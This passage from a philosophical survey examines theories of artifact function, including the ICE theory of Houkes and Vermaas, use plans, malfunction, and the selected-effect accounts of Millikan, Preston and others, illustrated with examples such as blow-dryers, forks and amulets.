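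Kroes tried to bridge the gap with rules of action. If such an engine will drive a pump, it makes sense for someone who wants to drive a pump to use one. De Ridder objects that rules like this are too easy to find. An electric guitar can smash a loudspeaker, so a guitarist who wants to smash one has the same kind of reason to use the guitar that way, but smashing loudspeakers is still not what guitars are for. In his view, Kroes had mixed up two tasks. We can explain how an object is able to do something by looking at the object alone, but to show that it is for doing that, we also have to look at its context, such as its history or the people who design and use it. If De Ridder is right, we could know everything about how an object works and still not know its function.

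Kroes and Meijers draw the problem as a triangle with structure, function and intention at its corners. If we place functions in the physical structure, we still have to explain how they relate to what people think. But it is also hard to explain how functions in the minds of designers and users relate to a particular piece of metal, and why the engineer has to choose that metal so carefully.

A second triangle has technical artifacts, physical objects and social artifacts at its corners. Social artifacts include codes of law and universities, and at first sight they differ from technical artifacts because they are not "kickable". Kroes and Meijers noticed early on that computer programs fit this scheme awkwardly, since they share some features with technical artifacts and others with social ones. They did not elaborate, but presumably they meant that a program does nothing until a physical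 machine runs it, yet one can understand much about the program without considering the machine, as one can understand money without knowing what coins are made of.

### From a goal to a use plan

Two members of the programme, Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, tried to connect the corners of the first triangle by asking what people do when they use and design things. Their central notion is the use plan, a series of actions a user can take with an object to reach a goal. Houkes (2008), in *Designing is the Construction of Use Plans*, takes driving as an example. A driver can fasten the seat belt before or after checking the fuel, but has to press the clutch before changing gear. The goal explains why some steps have a fixed order and others don't, and which steps belong in the plan. Releasing the hand brake is essential for someone who wants to drive away, but at best unnecessary for someone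 who only wants to listen to the radio in the garage.

Vermaas and Houkes (2003), in *Developing Plans of Use*, describe using a thing as carrying out such a plan. For example, John wants dry hair and believes that a blow-dryer will dry it, that there is electricity and that he has the necessary skill. He plugs the dryer in, switches it on, moves it about while rubbing his hair, and checks the result. If his hair is still wet, he carries on, gives up or gets a towel. He never has to consider what the dryer's function is.

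John's plan came from a designer. In a slightly condensed version of Vermaas and Houkes's account, the designer

1. takes up a goal that users have, and settles on the closest goal that seems achievable,
2. works out a series of actions by which users could reach it, and what physical capacity an object would need for its part in them,
3. describes an object with that capacity, if none exists yet, and checks the description against the plan,
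4. communicates the plan to the intended users, and
5. observes what some of them do and what comes of it, and returns to an earlier step if the result is too far from the goal.

The third step is optional, so someone who works out a new use for an existing object and tells other people about it has also designed something.

The fourth step is necessary. Installing explosives detectors in an airport would be useless if the staff were told only what the machines are for. Most products come with a manual, a demonstration or a picture on the box. Hardly anyone reads the manual for a teapot, but Houkes points out that designers can communicate in other ways, including through the object itself. For example, a handle shows people where to hold a cup if they are already familiar with handles.

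Communication also helps determine which of a designer's many intentions count, a problem that earlier intentionalists left open. Spencer Silver was trying to develop a strong glue and ended up with a very weak one. Later another designer found it ideal for removable notes. Houkes counts both plans as designs because somebody communicated each of them. The material was a failure under the first plan but a great success under the second. Ideas that Silver may have had but never passed on do not count.

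Vermaas and Houkes present this account as a reconstruction of how a rational designer would think, and they don't claim that actual designers work in such an orderly way. They also doubt that it suits every kind of engineering. They suggest that software designers may concentrate on describing something that performs certain functions and give much less thought to a plan for using it.

### The ICE theory

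A use plan says what to do with an object. To get from there to the object's function, Houkes and Vermaas ask when a person is justified in saying that the object is for something. They put the answer into a definition, which they revised several times. In Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, it has three conditions. Writing V for what the object can do, a person justifiably ascribes the capacity to V to an object x as its function, relative to a use plan p and an account A, if and only if

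- (I) the person believes that x has the capacity to V, and that p achieves its goal partly because x has this capacity,
- (C) the person can justify these beliefs on the basis of A, and
- (E) the person has either passed on p and these beliefs to others, or received p along with testimony that its designer held these beliefs.

The account A is whatever the person can offer as grounds, from a theory of heat to the word of a shop assistant.

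In the blow-dryer example, x is the dryer, V is blowing out warm air, and p is the series of actions that John went through to get dry hair. The dryer's designer meets condition I because she believes that the dryer can blow out warm air and that this is part of why the plan works. She meets C with her account A, which consists of calculations about the fan and heating wire, plus prototype tests. She meets E when the company prints instructions and sells the dryer. John meets the same conditions. He believes what the designer believes, but he bases his belief on the text on the box and perhaps a friend's recommendation. After a year of drying his hair, he can rely on his own experience instead.

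The dryer also hums, but humming isn't one of its functions under p, because nobody thinks it helps to dry John's hair. Vermaas and Houkes mention another plan, soothing a baby with the monotonous noise, and one of them reports that it works. If he recommends it to other parents, the same definition allows humming to count as a function of the dryer relative to the new plan.

An object's function therefore depends on the plan for using it, so one object can have several functions. An aspirin tablet is a painkiller for someone who takes a high dose occasionally and a blood thinner for someone who takes a low dose daily. This also helps explain the lighter socket in the old car, which fails under the plan for lighting cigarettes but succeeds under the plan for charging phones. Houkes and Vermaas admit that this relativity is hard to limit as a device takes on more tasks. A mobile phone is part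 of many definite plans, or perhaps not clearly part of any. A language model that responds to whatever people type is a more extreme case.

The definition is also stricter than Neander's view, on which a maker's hope is enough. De Ridder imagines a mad designer who glues matchsticks together to make a spacecraft. He has the intention but no account A that would justify his belief, so the matchsticks don't become a spacecraft. Houkes and Vermaas would also ask what grounds the maker of Baker's amulet had.

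This physical support is indirect, however, because a well-justified belief can still be false, as Röhl and Jansen (2014) point out in *Why functions are not special dispositions*. If a designer follows the best available theory and the theory is wrong, she may justifiably ascribe to the object a capacity it has never had. That is a problem if we want functions to rest on physical facts, though it helps if we want to say that the first can opener had a function even though it opened no cans.

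The name ICE refers to the three older kinds of theory that the account draws on, as Houkes and Vermaas (2010) explain in *Technical Functions*. The I stands for intentional theories, which they put first because designers' beliefs play the largest part in the account. The C stands for causal-role theories, on which a thing's function is its contribution to what a larger system does. Here the larger system is the plan, and the dryer contributes warm air. The E stands for evolutionist theories, on which functions come from a history of variation and selection.

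Condition E retains little of evolution. Röhl and Jansen call it very weak because it matters only to users who design nothing themselves and must rely on what others have told them about the designer's beliefs. An earlier version of the definition, which De Ridder quotes, required the plan's developers to have selected the object for its capacity. But that selection is one deliberate choice by a designer, and it doesn't require a population of rival objects to compete or leave copies. An inventor who explains a new gadget to a single friend satisfies condition E on the first day. Houkes and Vermaas would not object to this, since they reject theories that base artifact functions on selection alone.

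### A telephone without a microphone

Malfunction is the hardest case for the ICE theory. Suppose a practical joker has removed the microphone from De Ridder's telephone. As long as De Ridder doesn't know this, he justifiably believes that the phone can transmit his voice, so he can ascribe that function to it, and the phone malfunctions. When he finds out, he stops believing this. Condition I then fails, so he can no longer ascribe the function to the phone, and without that function the missing microphone would no longer count as a fault.

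De Ridder's remedy is to let the person believe that x has *or should have* the capacity. The person can believe that the phone would have transmitted his voice if nobody had interfered with it, or that it ought to, given what its designers communicated. For things that have worn out, De Ridder adds the belief that they once had the capacity.

Röhl and Jansen describe a somewhat different solution by Houkes and Vermaas, who distinguish having a capacity from exercising it, so a car with an empty tank can still drive, though it isn't driving now. For broken things, they appeal to maintenance and repair. A broken car malfunctions if it can be repaired, and has lost its function altogether if nobody could ever repair it. This fits how people talk about wrecks, but it has an odd consequence for cheap goods. A sealed light bulb that fails on its first evening is beyond repair, so by this standard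 it doesn't malfunction, though the buyer would surely still call it defective.

Röhl and Jansen conclude that a function is not a kind of capacity, because a malfunctioning object has its function but lacks the matching capacity. This seems correct, and De Ridder's amendment amounts to much the same thing, since it allows an object to have a function without the capacity. But the phrase "should have the capacity" now needs its own explanation.

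For the phone the explanation is simple, because other phones of the same design work and this one would too if the joker had left it alone. It is less simple when the design is at fault and no copy has ever had the capacity, because then we can't say that something went wrong with the particular copy. Of De Ridder's alternatives, only the designers' communication is left. They told people the thing would do V, and it doesn't.

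### The plate under the plant

Some uses have no designer in any ordinary sense. A plate under a potted plant catches the water that runs through, and nobody had to be given a plan to use it that way. Robert Cummins's causal-role theory, published in 1975, explains such cases easily. On this theory, a part's function is what it contributes to something that a system containing it can do. The pot, plant and plate form a system that keeps the plant alive without wetting the windowsill, and the plate contributes by holding water. It has this function whatever the potter had in mind and however many people use plates this way.

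Users have a great deal of influence under this theory, even though it doesn't mention them, because they put the systems together. Röhl and Jansen give the example of a heat exchanger, a device that moves heat from one fluid to another. Its function is heating in one installation and cooling in another, though it does physically the same thing in both.

Beth Preston calls functions of this kind system functions. She distinguishes them from proper functions, which she bases on a history of reproduction, and holds that artifacts have both. Holding food is the plate's proper function, and catching water is a system function it acquires on the windowsill. Because she accepts both kinds, Preston doesn't have to choose whether the potter or the gardener determines the plate's function. She also doesn't need system functions to distinguish what a thing is for from what it merely happens to do,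 which she argues they can't do.

An object's causal contributions can't determine its function on their own, because too many things contribute to something. Clouds play a central part in producing rain, so on a simple causal-role theory producing rain is a function of clouds. One could restrict the theory to systems that have goals, which is roughly Christopher Boorse's approach, or to systems that somebody set up on purpose. But if people's intentions pick out the right system, then, as Houkes and Vermaas observe, we still have to decide whose intentions count.

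Malfunction is a bigger difficulty. If the plate is cracked and the water runs through, it contributes nothing to keeping the windowsill dry, so it has no such function to fail at, just as a broken artifact has none on Boorse's view. This is tolerable for the plant saucer, because the owner may be annoyed about the windowsill but can't very well complain that the plate was supposed to keep it dry. The same conclusion is absurd for a smoke alarm with a dead sensor.

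Preston has also used cases of this kind against Houkes and Vermaas, arguing that what people do with things often has little to do with designers' efforts. Gardeners, for example, discovered for themselves that beer keeps slugs off vegetables. Houkes replies that a gardener who works out this use and passes it on is a designer, because "designer" names a role that anyone can play. In *Technical Functions*, the designers of the telephone likewise include Alexander Graham Bell, who developed it to help people who were hard of hearing, the engineers who adapted it for general communication, and parents who use one to listen in on a sleeping child.

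This answers the objection but concedes a good part of it. If everyone who finds a new use and mentions it to a neighbour is a designer, then saying that designers determine functions no longer gives the manufacturer special authority. The remaining disagreement is about private uses. Houkes treats making up a plan and only memorizing it as a borderline case of designing, whereas for Preston the plate has its system function whether or not its owner ever tells anyone.

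### A reason to use the drill

Maarten Franssen, another member of the Delft programme, approached malfunction from the user's side. In 2006 he argued that statements such as "this is a good drill" and "this drill is malfunctioning" are evaluative because they are about people's reasons. Someone who wants to make a hole has a reason to use a good drill and a reason not to use a malfunctioning one. Franssen extended this account to every statement that ascribes a function to an artifact.

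The analysis doesn't have to explain how a lump of steel could have an obligation. It also fits quite well with Silverstein's point about the cotton knife, because on Franssen's view the user is the one who has the reason, and it depends on what she wants.

But a reason not to use an object isn't enough to make it defective. Someone who wants to make a hole in a wall has a good reason not to use a spoon, but that doesn't make the spoon defective. We have to know that an object is for drilling before the user's reason can count against it. Franssen's analysis therefore explains what follows from a defect better than it explains what makes an object defective.

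According to Röhl and Jansen, Franssen has also suggested that when we say what an organ or artifact is supposed to do, we may only be expressing a rational expectation. They reply that this doesn't distinguish functions from anything else we can predict. We rationally expect a dropped stone to fall, and a stone that floated upwards would surprise us, but it wouldn't be defective.

De Ridder offers an explanation of the difference. His car has started every morning for a year, and he has regularly lulled a child to sleep by driving around in it. One day the car won't start, and another day the child won't sleep. Past experience gave him reason to expect both the car to start and the child to sleep, but only the first expectation has a further ground, which is that competent engineers designed the car to provide transport and said so. He would have had that ground on the day he bought the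 car, before he had any experience with it. Society also backs it up, because designers who don't deliver what people may expect of them can face sanctions. All this assumes that designers are generally competent and truthful, since otherwise their word would add nothing to a buyer's own experience.

### Three objections to the programme

In *Do Artifacts Have Dual Natures?*, the American philosopher Carl Mitcham (2002) welcomes the project but questions nearly every word of the project's title. He asks whether any artifacts are not technical, since people make all of them with some technique. He doubts that artifacts have a "nature" in any traditional sense and proposes "character" instead. He also asks why there should be only two natures, when artifacts have physical, chemical, structural and dynamic characteristics on one side, and uses, functions and intentions on the other. His most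 serious worry is that the division resembles Descartes's division between mind and body and may share its problems.

In *Reply to Critics*, Kroes and Meijers (2002) answer that "technical" is meant to exclude things like laws and stock markets, which depend mostly on human agreement. They would accept "engineered" instead. They count two natures because every property of an artifact is either intentional, like its function, cultural meaning and beauty, or not, like its chemistry. As for Descartes, they leave open whether functions ultimately reduce to physics. Engineers work with both kinds of description either way, and someone has to explain how the two fit together.

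The last point removes most of the worry about Descartes. The defence of having exactly two classes is weaker, because any feature divides things into those that have it and those that lack it. The division also puts many kinds of things into the intentional class, and Krist Vaesen later complained that the programme had covered only one of them.

Vaesen (2011), in *The functional bias of the dual nature of technical artefacts program*, accepts that artifacts have a physical and an intentional side, but denies that the intentional side consists only of function. In the 1920s a Dr Geyser developed the Tricho System, which removed unwanted hair by exposing clients' faces to X-rays for four minutes, often once a week for several months. It also caused skin cancer. Because the device performed its function, a theory that judges artifacts only by function gives no grounds for criticising it. Vaesen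 rejects the reply that the device's function was *safe* hair removal, because a razor must also not electrocute its user or be as loud as an aeroplane, and a description of the razor's function would never end if it had to include everything a razor should not do.

Vaesen's other examples concern makers. In 1986 the British firm W&T Avery replaced a shop scale with a new model because it wanted one that was easier to manufacture. The new scale did the same job with four main components, while some alternatives had up to eight. Microsoft released Windows 95 with, on one estimate, more than 13,000 known defects that it had decided to fix later, because it cared more about being first on the market than about perfection. The scale's simplicity and the program's bugs both reflect what the makers wanted, and neither is part of what the product is for. So Vaesen rejects the idea that designers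 mainly aim to help users reach their goals.

Vaesen says his argument complements the programme rather than undermines it, and earlier publications by its members contain parts of a reply. Kroes and Meijers listed beauty and cultural meaning among an artifact's intentional properties in 2002. Houkes wrote in 2008 that he was leaving out values such as safety as a first approximation. Vermaas and Houkes also explained why makers' private aims are not functions. An engineer may design a laser-guided saw partly to prove her skill and help her company conquer a market, but those are not goals of the plan she gives to people who want to saw wood.

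That handles the scale and Microsoft's timetable, but not the Tricho System, the X-ray machine. Its users also wanted to stay healthy. Vermaas and Houkes require the goals of a rational plan to be achievable together, so if we include the users' health among their goals, the plan for using the machine was a bad one. This seems to be their best reply. It lets them call the machine defective without describing its function endlessly, but only by judging the plan, which makes the standard for being defective wider than the standard for performing a function.

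Andrés Vaccari makes the opposite complaint in *Artifact Dualism, Materiality, and the Hard Problem of Ontology* (2011), that the programme neglects the physical side. He observes that every condition in the ICE definition is about what somebody believes, can justify or has communicated. The object itself matters only because it limits what people can reasonably believe. That may be a good theory of when people are entitled to say that a thing has a function, but the programme was supposed to explain what artifacts are. Vaccari adds that technologies often develop in ways nobody intended, as when text messaging grew out of a side feature of mobile phones.

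Houkes and Vermaas had conceded in 2004 that their theory was about ascribing functions and did little to settle what functions are. In 2009 Vermaas tried to go further with a version that leaves out the beliefs. In this version, x has the function of V-ing relative to plan p if x really has the capacity to V, the plan's success is partly due to that capacity, and the plan's designers selected x for it and communicated the plan. Vaccari objects that designers can only select an object for what they *believe* it can do. But Vaccari overlooks the first condition, which is about the object. A dryer that can't blow warm air fails it whatever anyone believes.

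The main problem with Vermaas's version is that it makes malfunction harder to explain. A dryer with a burnt-out wire no longer has the capacity to dry, so it no longer has that function, unless it still has the capacity and merely can't exercise it. Vermaas does distinguish having a capacity from being able to exercise it, but it is hard to believe that a dryer with a burnt-out wire still has the capacity. Basing functions on justified beliefs lets broken objects keep their functions but ties those functions less closely to physical facts, while basing them on actual capacities does the reverse. Neither version of the ICE theory fully avoids this conflict, which also arose among the tests for a theory of function.

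### Proper use and sensible use

If anyone can be a designer and every plan brings its own functions, we still need to know which plan sets the standard for an object's failure. Vermaas and Houkes distinguish two ways of judging use. Use is *proper* if it follows the plan that came with the object, and *rational* if the user's plan is a sensible way to reach their goal. Use can be either one without being the other, as the blow-dryer shows.

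| | Sensible plan | Senseless plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follows the designer's plan | Drying hair with the dryer as the manual describes | Following instructions that turn out not to work |
| Departs from it | Soothing a baby with the noise | Drying hair while taking a shower |

The parent who uses the noisy dryer for its hum isn't being foolish, but can't return it to the shop if it stops humming and still blows warm air. Professional designers' plans have a social and legal privilege, which Houkes traces to the division of labour between people who design for a living and people who don't. Professionals usually know more, and others rely on their word. Houkes adds that this doesn't make their plans rational, and that an amateur's plan may work just as well. De Ridder allows users to give an object a new proper function if their use of it gradually becomes widespread and standard, which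 may by now have happened to the lighter socket.

The privilege brings duties. Houkes imagines a driver who trades in her old car for one that is identical except for a catalytic converter. She fills it with leaded petrol, as she always has, and the converter clogs. If she complains that the car runs poorly, the dealer can answer that the plan for using it had changed and she didn't follow the new one. But she is not to blame if nobody gave her a way to know about the change.

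Communicating a plan for using a car doesn't excuse the designer if the plan was poor. Suppose the manual had recommended leaded petrol and the driver had followed it. She would have used the car properly, but the catalytic converter would still have clogged. The designer's plan is the default standard for judging the car only because the designer vouches for it as a good way for the driver to get where she wants to go. If the plan is poor, she can fault the car for failing to do what the designer led her to expect, even if it works exactly as planned.

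## Can a history of copying give an artifact a function that nobody intended?

Theories based on makers' intentions or use plans explain an artifact's function by what somebody had in mind. But a heart's function is to pump blood, and nobody planned that. Hearts also thump, and doctors can learn a lot from the sound, but thumping is not their function. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring, which inherited similar hearts, while the thumping was a by-product that did nothing to keep hearts in existence. On a selected-effect theory, this history matters because a thing's function is the effect of earlier things of its type that explains why such things still exist. If the same holds for artifacts, kettles are for boiling water because earlier kettles boiled water and people therefore made more of them. An artifact could then have a function that nobody intended.

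### Wright's formula and the leaking hose

In 1973 Larry Wright proposed a formula for organisms and artifacts alike. The function of X is Z if and only if

1. X is there because it does Z, and
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Bamford (2021), in *Function and forethought in design*, compares a porcupine's spines with the spikes on a gate. Porcupines still have spines because spines keep predators away, and people kept fitting spikes to gates because the spikes on earlier gates kept intruders out.

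In Christopher Boorse's counterexample, a scientist notices a leak in a hose that carries chlorine gas, but the gas knocks him out before he can mend it. Releasing gas is a consequence of the leak, and the leak is still there because it releases gas, since otherwise the scientist would have repaired it. Both clauses are true, yet nobody would say that the leak's function is to release gas.

The usual repair is to require a history of selection. The leak's effect explains only why that one leak persists. A heart exists because earlier hearts pumped blood, but this leak was not copied from earlier leaks that had knocked out scientists. Karen Neander defended such a theory for organisms, but she thought a designer's choice was enough to give an artifact its function.

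Philosophers disagree about how much selection the repair needs. Buller's *Etiological Theories of Function* (1998) distinguishes a strong version, on which a trait must have been selected over alternatives, from a weak one, on which it need only have helped its bearers' ancestors to reproduce. The weak version suits artifacts better because, as Artiga points out in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, an umbrella would still be for keeping off rain if no other type of umbrella had ever existed. Garson's *Functions and Populations* (2024) loosens a different requirement by counting effects that helped things persist as well as those that helped them reproduce. This lets Garson, like Nicholas Shea, treat learning as a source of functions.

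The best-known version of the theory is Ruth Millikan's. As Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, roughly summarizes it, an item A has the proper function F only if one of two things is true:

1. A is a copy of earlier items that actually did F, partly because of the features copied, and A exists because they did; or
2. A is the product of something that itself had the proper function of bringing about F, and that normally does so by producing an item like A.

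The first condition gives A a direct proper function and the second a derived one.

This definition has a strange consequence, which Millikan accepts. Suppose molecules came together by chance as an exact double of you. The thing in its chest would pump blood, but it would not be *for* pumping blood, because it would have no history. Millikan compares it to fool's gold, which can fool people who know what "gold" means. She isn't trying to capture what people have in mind when they talk about functions. William Harvey discovered what the heart is for without knowing about natural selection, just as people knew water before anyone knew it was H₂O. The consequence is less strange for artifacts, because intentionalists accept something similar. Baker denied that sheet metal painted by a cosmic ray was a stop sign, and on Millikan's view it wouldn't have a stop sign's function either.

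### How forks got their function

Eaton extends the theory to artifacts by way of domesticated animals, which people shape by choosing which ones breed. She argues that people have shaped their tools in much the same way. No single inventor devised the table fork. The first forks had two widely spaced prongs, for carving and serving. Later ones had three and then four tines, which carried food to the mouth better. In Eaton's account, a design succeeds when some members of a society value what it does, whether or not its maker intended it. People also whisk eggs and scratch their backs with forks, but the theory counts these uses as accidental rather than proper functions because they don't explain why people kept making forks.

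Crawford Elder gives the maker almost no role in determining what an artifact is for. He argues that many kinds of artifact are "copied kinds", as cats' whiskers are. Three properties go together in such a kind: a characteristic shape or make-up, a function that explains why things of that shape get copied, and a usual placement among other things. Whiskers help cats get about in the dark, and floor lamps do the same for people. Elder grants that an artisan has intentions when he makes a lamp, but the history of lamps began long before him and, in Elder's phrase, "shapes his shaping". So on this view we discover what lamps are for, as we discovered what whiskers are for. Elder concedes that neckties don't fit, because they don't seem to have a proper function.

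According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Beth Preston holds that a society that reproduces plates also reproduces the intention to make them. Nobody could intend to put a plate under a potted plant in a society without plates or potted plants. Preston thinks it makes no sense to ask whether the purpose or the function came first, because one social process produces both.

Preston's argument is a good corrective to the idea that a maker invents her purposes from nothing, but it doesn't show that her purposes explain nothing about what she makes. Even if a potter learned from others to want a rim on a plate, her wanting one is still part of why this plate has a rim. The argument makes it hard to separate intention from copying in ordinary cases, and an intentionalist can agree with that.

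To find a function that nobody intended, we need a case where people keep copying an artifact because of an effect they didn't intend. Artiga uses the totem pole, an example of what the sociologist Robert Merton called a latent function. A totem pole strengthens the identity of the group that puts it up, even if nobody in the group intends this. If groups kept making totem poles because of this effect, then strengthening group identity is one of the pole's functions. This causal link is essential and hard to establish. If people put up poles only to honour their ancestors, and would have done so whatever the effect on the group, then the stronger group identity is a by-product, just as the heart's thumping is a by-product of its pumping.

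Widespread use isn't enough to give an artifact a function either, as Bamford's history of fire escapes shows. From 1860, New York City required large tenements without a fireproof staircase to have fireproof balconies and stairs on the outside. Tenants used them to store belongings, dry washing and sleep. Many were useless in a fire because they were badly built or blocked, or ran past the windows of burning apartments. But landlords put them up because the law required a way out of a fire, so drying washing never became their function. Bamford concludes that intended use determines function. The example supports equally well the idea that function depends on why people kept making the thing, at least against the view that function is whatever most people do with it.

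### Bad copies and changed functions

If an object gets its function from a history of copying, it can malfunction, because that history doesn't depend on what the object can do now. Millikan considers a can opener that won't open a can no matter how hard anyone forces it. It exists because earlier can openers opened cans, so it is supposed to open cans.

Paul Sheldon Davies objects that if hearts form a type because earlier ones pumped blood, a heart that can't pump lacks the property that defines the type, so it doesn't belong to the type and can't be a defective member of it. The same problem came up with the very bad house. The natural reply is that an item belongs to a type because it was copied from earlier members, while its function depends on what those members succeeded in doing. A can opener with a blunt wheel is still a can opener because somebody copied it from other can openers,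 even if they copied it badly. The theory can accept that the difference between a bad copy and something that isn't a copy is a matter of degree.

Copying also gives a standard that doesn't depend on a product's own drawings. If a kettle's design makes the handle too hot to hold, every kettle made to that design has the same fault, so there is no sound copy to compare it with. But the handle descends from earlier handles, which people kept copying because they stayed cool enough to hold. The new handle fails at what handles are for, even though the factory followed the drawings exactly.

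An artifact's function can also change when copying comes to depend on a new effect. Eaton's example is the Basset Hound. Breeders originally selected for long ears because they trapped scent near the dog's nose, but in the United States hardly anyone has hunted with Bassets for a very long time. Breeders still select for long ears because buyers find them cute, so the ears have a new function even though they have barely changed. The phonograph's function has changed more than once. Manufacturers tried discs of rubber, shellac and celluloid before settling on vinyl, which suited home listening best. After digital music replaced records for home listening, disc jockeys became some of the main buyers, because they can stop a record or spin it backwards by hand.

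How this applies to objects that already exist is less clear. Carmakers now copy the lighter socket because it powers phones, so a new socket is for powering phones. The socket in a forty-year-old car was copied from earlier sockets because they lit cigarettes. If only an object's own ancestry counts, the old socket is still for lighting cigarettes, the same conclusion that counted against strict intentionalism. Eaton holds that functions belong mainly to types and only secondarily to individual objects. That would let the old socket share the type's new function, but then an object's function could change because of what a factory does decades after making it.

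### Chameleons and new can openers

Copying can't explain the function of something with no ancestors, so Millikan added derived functions. Her main example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, is a chameleon that turns a shade of brown no chameleon has ever been before. The shade has no history of hiding chameleons, but its function is plainly to hide this one. It gets that function from the mechanism that changes the animal's colour. That mechanism has a history, and its direct function is to hide chameleons by matching their skin to their surroundings. If the mechanism goes wrong and turns the skin bright yellow, the yellow is still supposed to hide the animal.

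For artifacts, the mechanism is an intention. Millikan holds that people have intentions because, over our evolutionary history, intentions tended to bring about what people intended, and that doing so is their direct function. When an inventor sets out to make a new kind of can opener, her intention is supposed to result in something that opens cans, so the device she makes has the derived function of opening them. It has that function even if it works in a way nobody has tried before, or doesn't work at all.

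Bamford remarks that the explanation still rests on intentions. That is true of the new can opener, since only the inventor's intention makes it a can opener rather than an odd piece of scrap. But Millikan explains why the intention determines this, whereas ordinary intentionalism assumes that it does. Eaton complained that it would take magic to get a purpose from a maker's mind into a lump of metal. On Millikan's account, no magic is needed, because the metal gets its purpose in the same way that a patch of brown skin gets the function of camouflage.

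Preston rejects derived functions because she thinks they favour designers arbitrarily. Users' intentions have the same evolutionary history as designers' intentions. So, by her reasoning, if the inventor's purpose gives the can opener a function, a cook's purpose should give her fork the function of scraping pans. Millikan could answer that, by her definition, derived functions belong only to *products*, and the cook uses the fork but didn't produce it.

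An object's direct and derived functions usually agree, because someone who copies a can opener wants it to open cans. When they differ, it is harder to say which one determines whether the object is defective. Suppose a jeweller copies the shape of a table fork to make a hair comb. If the tines are too soft to spear meat, nobody will call the comb defective, so the maker's purpose seems to set the standard. Now suppose a manufacturer copies an ordinary smoke alarm but cares only that it passes inspection. If the alarm stays silent in a fire, the family using it will call it defective whatever the manufacturer intended, so the history of smoke alarms seems to set the standard. Millikan's rough definition gives each object both functions and doesn't rank them.

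### Prototypes that fail

Preston does without derived functions, so she concludes that a truly novel artifact has no proper function. According to Bamford, she allows that a new can opener that works has the system function of opening cans, because it contributes to the practice of preserving and storing food. One that doesn't work has neither kind of function, so its inventor would be wrong to think it had failed at what it was for.

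Preston softens this by arguing that hardly anything is truly new. Even the phonograph had close precursors. About twenty years before Edison, Leon Scott de Martinville built a machine that recorded sound but couldn't play it back, and Charles Cros designed one that did both a few months before Edison's patent. If most inventions are variations on something older, most of them inherit a function. This helps explain how some parts of a prototype can have functions. The handles of the first can opener, for example, descended from other handles whose function was gripping. But when a prototype fails, the fault is often in the new part, which inherits the least from earlier artifacts.

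Françoise Longy tries to find a history of selection in the testing of prototypes. Suppose engineers crash-test a dozen triggers for car airbags and one of them, M12, does best. Longy holds that M12 then has a selected function, because the engineers picked it over its rivals for an effect it really had. Bamford objects that the engineers would have had no reason to crash-test M12 unless it was already supposed to trigger an airbag. He adds that the manufacturer may choose another trigger, M6, anyway because it is cheaper to install. The first objection is more serious, because Longy's theory gives a function to the winner of the test, but the losers also failed at something, and to say so we need a standard set before the results come in.

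### Charms and remedies that never worked

Amulets have the opposite problem, since people have made them in great numbers for centuries and none has ever worked. Preston calls the purposes of such things "phantom functions". People all over the world wear the nazar, an eye-shaped charm, to keep off the evil eye. A nazar has many ancestors, but none of them ever stopped an evil eye, so doing so can't be a selected effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is much harder to deny that such things have functions than to deny that failed prototypes do, because there are so many things with phantom functions, including religious objects and medicines that don't work.

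A selected-effect theorist could look for a different effect. If people keep buying charms because wearing one calms them, then calming people is a selected effect, and possibly one that nobody intended. That may well be true of some charms, but it gives the wrong account of how they fail. Oscillococcinum is a homeopathic remedy made from duck liver and heart, diluted, according to Artiga, to one part duck to 10^400 parts water. A customer who takes it and gets worse complains about her illness, and would hardly be satisfied to hear that the remedy had performed its unintended function of reassuring her.

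In 2013 Preston changed her definition to make room for phantom functions. An item now has the function of producing an effect if producing that effect, whether or not it actually does so, helps to explain how people have used earlier items of the type, and if this use contributed to those items being reproduced. Bamford tests this on baldness lotions, which sold well but grew no hair. Growing hair therefore can't explain why people used them. The lotions didn't make men taller either, and nobody thinks that was their function. The only difference between the two effects is that people bought the lotions hoping for hair, so the new definition seems to depend on people's purposes after all.

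*The Problem of Phantom Functions* (2017) argues that Preston's new criterion can't explain why a thing is *supposed* to have the effect, and that it conflicts with her own account of how copies of a new prototype get their functions. The first objection is central because a selected-effect theory gets its standard from past success. If past belief can replace past success, the theory has to explain why a belief that was always false should set a standard.

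Phantom functions are awkward for some other theories too. Koslicki and Massin (2025), in *Artifact-Functions*, use what they call faith-based artifacts to argue that a maker's intention to produce a certain kind of thing doesn't guarantee that the product belongs to that kind. They accept that a thing must depend on intentions to be an artifact at all, but they hold that its capacities determine what kind of artifact it is. On an approach like theirs, the nazar is presumably an artifact but not a protective device, even if its maker meant it to be one.

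### The challenge from Vermaas and Houkes

In 2003 Pieter Vermaas and Wybo Houkes turned these difficulties into a general challenge. They tested theories of function on four points: accidental uses, malfunction, physical support and new inventions. They argued that theories which rely on copying and leave out intentions fail on new inventions. They concluded that only a theory based on intentions could pass all four tests, and offered an early form of their ICE theory.

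Preston (2003), in *Of marigold beer*, replied that theories based on intentions, including theirs, fail the first test because users, like designers, have purposes. Since neither kind of theory passes every test, she suspects that the tests are inconsistent with one another. She would give up the one about inventions to preserve the social side of function, which people notice most about artifacts.

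Preston's argument applies most directly to theories that use intentions alone or copying alone. Millikan's theory uses both, so it can distinguish the fork's function from the cook's use of it and still give the new can opener a function. Preston rejects the derived functions that make this possible, but someone who accepts them has less reason to think the tests are inconsistent.

A theory that denies functions to new inventions also excludes more than it may seem to. Preston argues that individual designers can't assign functions because they don't control what society goes on to copy. Bamford answers with the Building Code of Australia. An open spectator stand for 120 people needs exits with a total clear width of at least 1.25 metres, and one for 280 people needs 3 metres. The code covers stands of sizes that nobody may ever build. An architect with a new kind of exit can use calculations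 and tests to show that it would let the crowd out in time. Letting the crowd out is therefore the exit's function while it is still a drawing, before any such exit has been used in a fire. Past fires have influenced the code by providing evidence about which exits work, but exits don't get their function from that history.

Bamford objects more broadly that copying artifacts always involves looking ahead. If a country is about to go metric, manufacturers stop making rulers in inches, however well those rulers have served. People copy what they expect to be useful, and past success matters to them as a reason for expecting it. That seems right about why people copy things, but it doesn't refute Millikan. Manufacturers' expectations can be part of how past success leads to new copies. Even a ruler in inches made the year before the change exists because earlier ones measured well.

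### Artiga's two aspects

Artiga tries to keep the strengths of both kinds of theory. An effect F is a *paradigm* case of an artifact's function if and only if

1. the artifact belongs to a type that people have reproduced at least partly because things of that type did F, and
2. somebody with control over the artifact designs it, produces it or intends to use it for F.

Under the control requirement, a person cannot turn the Eiffel Tower into a bird's nest just by thinking of it as one. The requirement is fairly weak, since moving an object, or even deliberately leaving it alone, can count as control.

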